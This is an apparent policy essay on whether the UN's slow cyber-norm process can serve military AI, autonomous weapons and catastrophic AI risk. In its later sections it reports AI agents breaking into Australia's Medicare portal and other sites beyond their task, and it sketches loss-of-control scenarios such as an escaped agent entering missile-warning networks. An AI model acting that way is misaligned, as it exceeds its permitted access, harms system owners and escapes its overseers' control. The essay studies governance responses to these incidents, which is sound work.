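These dates for AI are illustrations, not forecasts, because they rest on a single case and much of its timing was accidental. If the first cyber expert group had agreed on a report in 2005, that step would have taken seven years instead of twelve, and the matching date for AI would be 2031 instead of 2036. The date for a permanent body depends just as heavily on the failure of the 2017 expert group and on the decision to give the second OEWG a five-year term.

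The result also depends on the starting date. States began discussing autonomous weapons, one kind of military AI, under a separate treaty in 2014. Applied from that date, the cyber intervals would put an expert group in 2020 and a first consensus report in 2026. Those talks actually had an expert group by 2017 and agreed principles by 2019, but then slowed badly, so early progress is poor evidence that talks will finish quickly.

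Experience with cyber could speed up or delay the UN's work on military AI. Diplomats no longer have to invent the formats for talks or the basic vocabulary. But opponents have also seen that a request for governments' views can lead to a much larger process, and in 2025 the United States objected to "starting down" that path at all.

Even a much shorter timetable might be too slow. According to Klare, American forces used AI to help find targets in Iran between February and April 2026, before UN members had held their first meeting on the subject.

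### The early agreement on law

The biggest difference in AI's favour is that the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI affirmed that international law applies. Cyber diplomats had spent fifteen years reaching the same point. Their work probably made the affirmation easier to include for AI, because by 2024 few governments wanted to argue that the UN Charter doesn't apply to new technologies.

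The fifteen-year head start overstates AI's progress, though. In 2013 the American, Russian and Chinese experts all accepted the sentence applying international law to cyber, but Russia voted against the AI resolution and the United States voted against its successor. When France accused Russia of cyberattacks in 2025, it could cite commitments that Russia had accepted, but it could not cite the Assembly's texts on military AI in the same way. Russia's treaty obligations still bind it in war, whatever weapons it uses, but it has not endorsed the Assembly's description of how far they apply to military AI.

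According to Bruun and colleagues, the expert group on autonomous weapons, which includes Russia and the United States, has reached consensus that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The group also agrees that humans must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

Neither the vote nor the consensus settles how the law applies, the question on which the cyber talks also stalled. If AI follows cyber in this respect, states will have affirmed early that the law applies but will argue over how it applies for as long as they did on cyber.

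### How the sponsors and opponents changed places

Russia started the cyber item, and for years the United States was its main critic. The Netherlands and South Korea started the AI item, and by 2025 both Russia and the United States opposed it.

Whether a country leads or trails in a technology only partly explains these positions. On cyber in 1998, Russia was behind and wanted limits, while the United States led and resisted them. The United States, which leads in AI, has also resisted limits there since 2025. But Russia still opposes the AI resolution even though it is well behind the United States, and the United States sponsored the text in 2024, when it led the field.

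Russia seems to care more about who wrote the text. It called the AI resolutions a Western project, but it also drafted an AI resolution of its own. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved that resolution in November 2026, as Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian text covers only non-military uses, however, so Russia may simply want to keep its own weapons free of new rules while it promotes rules for other uses of AI.

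Each change in the American position followed a change of president. The United States voted alone against the cyber resolution from 2005 to 2008, under George W. Bush, and co-sponsored it in 2010, under Barack Obama. It sponsored the AI resolution under Joe Biden and voted against the next one under Donald Trump. Its current opposition may not outlast his administration.

The sponsors of the AI text can take some encouragement from Russia's persistence on cyber. Russia kept reintroducing its resolution even though the United States voted against it, so a second expert group was ready to meet when the Obama administration became more cooperative.

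The United States or Russia, and sometimes both, always pushed the cyber talks forward. After the split of 2018, each had created a group that it wanted to succeed. Neither has a comparable stake in the Assembly's work on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea have wide support, including 63 co-sponsors in 2025, according to the United Nations transcript, but they cannot offer either power much in return for its cooperation. China, which did not oppose either of the first two resolutions, could become a more useful partner.

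Votes have also become more common on the First Committee's texts. The General Assembly adopted the first cyber resolution without a vote in 1998. In December 2025 it voted on 49 of the committee's 63 texts, according to the United Nations. A divided vote on AI is therefore less alarming than it would have been in 1998.

### Proposals for a negotiating body

Military AI still has no GGE or OEWG, though the "structured dialogue" in the First Committee's 2026 draft could become one. The draft followed a suggestion from the South Korean ambassador Song Si-Jin. Klare reports that Song asked states at the Geneva meeting to spend the following months considering next steps for the Assembly.

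Several people have proposed going further, though usually without choosing between the two formats used for cyber. Guterres recommended a dedicated and inclusive process in 2025. An OEWG would fit that description better than a GGE, which would exclude most UN members. Vestner and Cleobury have raised the possibility of a single permanent forum, which would take AI directly to a stage that the cyber talks reached only after 28 years.

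Russia and Belarus prefer the UN Disarmament Commission, where Russia could block any recommendation. That body has agreed on recommendations only rarely this century.

Governments draw different lessons from cyber. The Netherlands, which co-leads the AI resolution, said in *UNGA 1C80* (2025) that it "looks back positively" at the OEWG's progress towards a common understanding of responsible state behaviour. It did not propose copying the cyber talks, but its praise suggests what kind of result it would welcome on AI. Iran cited the long dispute over how the law applies in cyberspace to warn against declaring too early that it fully applies to AI.

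At the end of the cyber talks, the OEWG's chair, Burhan Gafoor, urged delegations to keep to a single track, Digital Watch reports. Discussions of military AI are already spread over the First Committee, the REAIM summits, the separate talks on autonomous weapons and the new forum UNIDIR has announced. Many small foreign ministries, unlike large ones, cannot follow all of these.

American opposition would also affect a GGE and an OEWG differently. The cyber expert groups were influential because all five permanent members of the Security Council had a seat, so a GGE on AI would be much less useful without an American expert. An OEWG could continue with whichever states attended. A government that stayed away could not block consensus, but it would not have agreed to the outcome either.

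### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Talks on autonomous weapons show how requiring consensus might affect negotiations on military AI more broadly. Once switched on, these weapons can find, choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have mainly discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons, such as blinding lasers, that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The convention has 128 member countries, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and any one of them can block a decision.

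Since 2017 the convention has had its own GGE. Unlike the small cyber GGEs, it is open to all members of the convention. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024), a handful of major military powers have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations.

In 2023 the members asked the group to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The group could therefore draft parts of an agreement without anyone conceding that it would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept what diplomats called a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks.

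Bruun and colleagues describe three disputes over that text in 2025, all of which affected how much it would cover:

- **Lethality.** China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to drop it, because a system that wounds people or destroys buildings might otherwise escape the rules.
- **Identifying targets.** India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets themselves, partly to keep guided missiles out. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Under the narrower wording, a drone that chose from a list of possible targets supplied by an operator might not count.
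- **Human control.** Most states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross thought that humanitarian law already implies this requirement. The United States saw it as useful guidance and not as an existing legal duty.

Support for moving to negotiations grew anyway. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

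On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Reaching a consensus that included Russia and the United States was a real achievement, but the text lost wording on human control and on protection in the process, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21. The head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that the American and Russian governments and their allies had tried to weaken the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

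The convention's members met in November for their seventh review conference. In a video message, Guterres asked them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Russia was still holding up the talks with a day to go, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots'* (2026).

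On 21 November the members agreed to spend two more years on the subject and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Deen's "dead end" is a little harsh, because the talks continue and now have a text to work from. But Guterres and the Red Cross had asked in 2023 for a finished treaty by 2026, and governments have not yet agreed to start negotiating one.

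### What the Assembly's votes added

The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by vote every year since 2023. In committee, 164 states supported the first resolution, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed. Many governments then told the Secretary-General they were frustrated with the convention's expert group, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

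The second resolution, in 2024, got 161 votes in committee and created talks in New York open to every UN member, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Ninety-six states attended in May 2025. They could discuss police use of autonomous weapons, the spread of these weapons to armed groups, and other subjects that the convention largely leaves aside because it concentrates on humanitarian law.

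The third resolution was weaker. It encouraged further exchanges but did not arrange any, and it called on the convention's members to finish their own text. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls it "extremely disappointing" that the Assembly again failed to reflect the majority's wish for treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 states in favour in 2026, almost the same number as at the start.

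These votes complicate the case against consensus. The consensus rule stopped the convention's members from opening negotiations that many of them wanted, but the Assembly has no such rule, and a majority there could have started treaty talks at any time and did not. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states still considered the convention the best forum in 2025, at least for the time being. This is probably because the major military powers take part in it, and a treaty they ignored would leave out many of the most important weapons.

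### Votes or consensus for military AI?

States have secured earlier arms treaties by abandoning consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China joined in 2020, but Russia and the United States are still not parties. Governments also banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through talks outside the UN, without China, Russia or the United States. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. States can make a treaty without the main military powers, but its members may find it hard to keep to it when a powerful neighbour has not joined.

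For military AI, it makes sense to organize discussions by majority vote and adopt norms by consensus. A majority can create a working group, commission reports and keep the subject on the agenda, as Russia did for cyber over US objections. No power should be able to prevent other governments from talking. Norms need consensus because their value depends largely on whether the states with the most advanced armed forces accept them. The eleven cyber norms would be much less useful if Russia, China and the United States had not all agreed to them.

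A group working by consensus may never finish, or may finish by removing the most important words. The Assembly could reduce this risk by giving an AI group a deadline and deciding in advance to vote on the chair's text if consensus failed. Opponents would then have a reason to bargain, because they could no longer block the text by refusing to agree. They might also walk out. A walkout would have seriously damaged the cyber talks of 2015, when the major powers were all taking part. It would do less damage to talks on military AI now, since the United States did not attend the first meeting.

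Voting too early is also risky. A later American administration that wanted to return might reject the finished text because it had not helped to write it. A deadline a few years away would give Washington time to change its mind. For autonomous weapons, 2028 is the obvious date, and the Assembly could announce well before then that it will open negotiations itself if the convention's members fail again.

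## Would the same path work for catastrophic AI risk?

The Assembly's talks on military AI cover only what armed forces do with the technology, but AI could also cause harm on a very large scale with no army involved. The risks fall roughly into three kinds:

- Escalation through military use: AI speeds up a crisis or gives commanders false information, and a limited clash becomes a major war.
- Misuse by non-state actors: terrorists use a model to help make a pathogen, or criminals send AI agents to shut down hospitals and power grids.
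- Loss of control: a private developer's system acts against the developer's wishes, and nobody stops it in time.

One event could involve more than one of these. For example, if a company's escaped agent got into a missile-warning network, loss of control could lead directly to escalation.

### Which UN forum covers which risk?

| Risk | UN forums that deal with it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation through military use | First Committee; talks on autonomous weapons; Security Council during a crisis | No agreed limits on military AI |
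| Misuse by non-state actors | First Committee, on military AI reaching armed groups; Global Mechanism, on cyberattacks; Security Council, on weapons of mass destruction | No rules on access to civilian models |
| Loss of control | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI; one Security Council briefing | No power over developers |

The First Committee's resolutions list escalation and the spread of military AI to non-state groups as risks, and its text on nuclear command addresses the most dangerous case of escalation. But the committee's work on military AI excludes civilian systems.

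The Assembly has handled civilian AI separately from military AI since 2024, when it adopted one resolution led by the United States and another led by China. The South China Morning Post reported that more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored the Chinese text, which calls for equal opportunities in the "non-military domain". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that China broadly supported a separate resolution on military AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

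In August 2025 the Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on its governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). It approved the panel's forty members in February 2026 by a large majority, over strong US objections (Newsday, 2026). The panel assesses scientific evidence and the Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it. Neither can make rules, and both deal only with non-military AI.

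This division lets a government that refuses to discuss its weapons at the UN still support a text about AI in schools and hospitals. But the division works badly for general-purpose models, because the same model can write school lessons and help an air force choose targets.

### Where does a dangerous civilian system belong?

Suppose a company trains a model that can find unknown software flaws and break into the networks that run power stations. Because the company and its customers are civilian, the panel and the Dialogue seem the right places to discuss the model. But the model could also do damage in other countries, which is a matter of international security and suggests the First Committee should discuss it. The committee's texts on AI, however, would cover the model only once armed forces used it.

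The First Committee never confined its cyber talks to military systems. Its resolutions deal with information and communications technologies "in the context of international security", and the eleven norms cover civilian power grids, commercial software and the reporting of security flaws. A future resolution could use the same phrase for AI, and so include civilian systems that might seriously harm other countries.

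The Global Mechanism can already discuss some AI risks, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, because that is a matter of ICT security whoever built the agent. It has much less reason to discuss a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or whether a company should train a more capable model at all.

Moving civilian AI into a disarmament committee would have drawbacks. Brazil has warned against treating AI too much as a security matter, and developing countries could reasonably fear that talk of dangerous models would become an excuse to deny them useful ones. Sponsors could reduce that fear by limiting the agenda item to severe cross-border harm. That would not satisfy the United States, which objects to UN governance of AI in any committee.

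### The Second Committee's divided vote

Civilian AI has been no easier a subject for the Assembly lately. In late November 2026, its Second Committee passed Russia's AI draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes, which attributes the count to the UN's press release of 25 November. Kommersant (2026) reports the same votes for and against but only 42 abstentions. The figure attributed to the UN is probably the right one.

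Less than four weeks earlier, 171 states had supported the First Committee's draft on military AI. The Russian text was hardly more demanding. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development and supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to Kommersant, it also called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

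Many of the objections concerned procedure. On behalf of the European Union, Ireland objected that Russia's text did not keep to a previous commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to procedure. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

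Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay important decisions. Distrust of Russia probably did cost the draft some votes, but the procedural worry was not just a pretext, because a new resolution about two bodies that already have mandates can reopen agreements countries have already reached. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue.

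The plenary was due to consider the draft in December. Adopting it would do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because none of its reported provisions would require a developer or a government to make a dangerous system safer.

### A difference in kind

The cyber norms mainly concern how states use a technology. They do not limit the capability of the hacking tools that a state or company may build. They also do not give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory or military unit, or to order a halt to an activity.

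Current proposals on frontier AI would require exactly these things. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, outlines national legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Yoshua Bengio's proposals to the Security Council add licensing and shared incident reports.

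| Proposal for frontier AI | Nearest cyber norm | What the norm lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities | A duty, a deadline and a definition of an incident |
| Outside testing of models | Take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain | A right to inspect |
| Licences for developers | None | – |
| Power to block training | None | – |

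Inspection matters because a developer may know about a problem long before anyone else does. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If the allegation is true, an outside evaluator with access to the test records might have warned others before the attack, but the eleven norms would not have given diplomats a right to see those records.

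Another difference is that the cyber norms have so far been most useful after an attack, when a victim can cite them to accuse the attacker and win support. States can learn from a blackout and respond better to the next one, but a well-founded accusation would be of little use after a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Rules for that kind of risk have to work before the harm, which usually means checking what developers do while an AI system still looks harmless.

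### The Medicare breach

A case from June 2026 shows how far the existing norms reach. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

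The Australian government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company said the model, which it used only internally, did not have the same safeguards as its public products (Xinhua, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*).

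OpenAI's security team documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff first looked at it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI therefore caused most of the delay, but the government added to it.

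The two cyber norms that directly restrain hacking do not apply to OpenAI, because it is a company and they concern what states do. Four other parts of the cyber framework come closer to applying.

The norm on territory covers only what a government knowingly allows. If the agent ran on servers in the United States, the norm would apply to the American government. But OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach in June, so the government can hardly have known about it then, and by September the attack was over. A strict reading of "internationally wrongful act" would exclude the breach anyway, because no state was behind it. If the servers were in a third country, the norm would apply to that country's government, which might have no influence over OpenAI.

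Governments could find it harder to rely on the knowledge requirement. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and outside researchers later found that its agents had also hijacked a German wiki site and the coding platform RubyGems in May. After that, a government could no longer claim not to know that companies on its territory were running agents that broke into other people's systems. States have not settled whether such general knowledge is enough or whether the government must know about a particular attack. Settling this would do more for AI safety than affirming again that the norm exists.

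The norm on assistance would have required even less, because it covers only requests for help with attacks on critical infrastructure. Australia could not ask for help with a breach it had not discovered. Once it knew of the breach, it could have asked Washington to help obtain OpenAI's records, but the two governments might have disagreed over whether a statistics portal is critical infrastructure. Australia may not have needed to ask, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became known.

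The norm on vulnerability reporting fits best, and in a sense everyone followed it. Services Australia had an inbox for such reports, and OpenAI eventually used it to describe the flaw and offer evidence. But the norm sets no deadline, and it covers flaws rather than break-ins. A researcher who finds a flaw and a company whose agent has already exploited one can both send a "vulnerability report". The agency's staff began by checking whether the flaw was real, which is sensible for an ordinary tip-off but too slow for an intrusion that had already happened.

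The contact directory connects governments, so OpenAI could not have used it directly. The company could have told an American agency in August, and that agency could have contacted its Australian counterpart, but the directory's terms would not have required either step. The United States and Australia are also close allies with many better ways to reach each other.

The directory might be much more useful in a case that went differently. If an American company's agent had broken into a government network in Iran, and Iranian analysts had spotted the intrusion while it was going on, they would probably have suspected the US government. A message through the directory and a quick answer that a company had lost control of a test could have prevented retaliation, but only if Iran believed the answer and the US government could find out the truth from the company within hours.

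National law did not fill the gap either. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that three US states, California, Illinois and New York, require AI developers to disclose only the most serious incidents. An incident counts if it involves over 50 deaths or injuries, a billion dollars in damage, or deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A few copied files fall far short of the first two thresholds. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a different problem with hacking law, which assumes that a human intended the break-in.

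OpenAI has since apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Australia plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

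Governments have already written a much stricter disclosure rule for nuclear accidents. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must "forthwith" notify other states that an accident may physically affect. A similar rule for AI would have to bind the developer as well as the state, because the developer is usually the first to know about an accident.

### The case for the cyber path

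The path's most obvious attraction is that every UN member state can take part. The Medicare breach shows that a system built in one country can harm another that had no say in building it. Governments also want to discuss AI. In the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about it, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

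The usual reply is that most of these countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and the United States, which has several, is the least willing to accept UN rules. This is a serious weakness, but AI companies want to sell their products abroad, so governments that agreed on testing standards could still make meeting them a condition of sale. This would affect models a company sells more than internal ones, like the model that got into the Medicare portal.

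Supporters can also point to the early agreement on international law in the Assembly's first resolution on military AI. Critics can answer that this law mostly binds states and contains little about private laboratories. It does bear on laboratories indirectly, because the International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

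The UN's International Law Commission went further in 2001, in draft articles on hazardous activities that could cause significant harm across borders. Under these articles, a government should authorise such an activity in advance, base its decision on a risk assessment, and notify affected states of an emergency without delay. These duties are close to what people now propose for frontier AI. However, the articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", which might include a blackout but not copied files. States have also never turned them into a treaty.

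Incident contacts are probably the easiest part of the cyber process to reuse for AI. States could add AI specialists to the existing directory, agree on what counts as an AI incident, and run exercises in which a company's AI agent escapes. Governments can do all this without agreeing on who should control AI. A list of officials cannot stop a dangerous system, but it could help governments warn one another and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, provided developers promptly told their own governments about incidents.

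The Assembly's texts can also become the basis for a treaty. It adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963, and by January 1967 states had turned much of it into the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The cyber norms, by contrast, have not led to a treaty after eleven years. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the space treaty, while the major powers still disagree about whether a cyber treaty is desirable. An Assembly text on AI would help treaty negotiators if those powers decided to negotiate, but it probably could not make them do so.

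### The case against it

Critics could object that this path is too slow for AI. The eleven cyber norms took 17 years, while AI developers release more capable models every few months. A text that named particular abilities or amounts of computing power could be out of date before the plenary voted on it.

Supporters can reply that governments sometimes move much faster after a disaster. They adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. But they negotiated it through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had technical staff and an established role in nuclear safety, and AI has no comparable agency. Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan when the aim is to prevent one, so the Chernobyl example supports building the institution beforehand.

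The cyber norms are also voluntary, and states have kept carrying out the kinds of attack the norms discourage. This objection is weaker for private AI developers than for state hackers, because a government that accepts a voluntary norm on testing AI can turn it into national law and fine companies that ignore it. Governments are usually more willing to police companies than their own intelligence services, and they can do it in public.

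Governments also compete. A government may hesitate to impose costly tests if it thinks a rival's companies will skip them, and a voluntary norm gives it no way to check. Michael Kratsios's warning to the Security Council against "global governance" suggests that a UN recommendation would not persuade the current US administration to impose such tests. Voluntary norms could therefore spread good practice among governments that already want it, but they would do little to restrain governments that are racing each other.

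The hardest objection to answer is that the General Assembly cannot compel action in an emergency. If a dangerous system were spreading across networks in several countries, the Assembly could not order anyone to shut down a data centre. A 1950 procedure lets it meet in emergency special session within 24 hours when a veto has blocked the Security Council, but it can only recommend action. The Council could order a shutdown, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, could each veto the order.

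No UN body would be the first to act in such an emergency anyway, because the company and the government with authority over the data centre could cut the power much faster than diplomats could agree on a text. States would therefore need to arrange in advance who may order a shutdown, how quickly a company must comply, and whom the government must warn abroad. The Assembly could recommend such arrangements, but it could not make a reluctant government adopt them.

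### Which risk fits the path best?

Escalation through military use of AI fits the cyber path best, because governments command their own armed forces and can keep promises about them. Contact points and other confidence-building measures were also invented for this kind of risk. But states would still have trouble checking one another's promises, since a targeting program is as easy to hide as a hacking tool.

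The same path could work in part for misuse by non-state actors. No government wants terrorists to have a pathogen, so states have a common interest that they often lack when discussing one another's cyber operations. They could agree to make companies protect their models from theft and to help one another investigate attacks. But one careless country could undo much of this by letting a developer publish a dangerous model for anyone to download.

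Of the catastrophic AI risks, loss of control is the least suited to the First Committee path. The people who most need to change their behaviour work for a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, and the important safeguards are tests, inspections and the power to stop. An agreement between those two governments could cover most of the leading developers without waiting for 191 other states. The General Assembly might then extend it to everyone, much as it did with the experts' cyber norms in 2015. But that experts' group included all the strongest powers, and an agreement on frontier AI would require the US government to want one.
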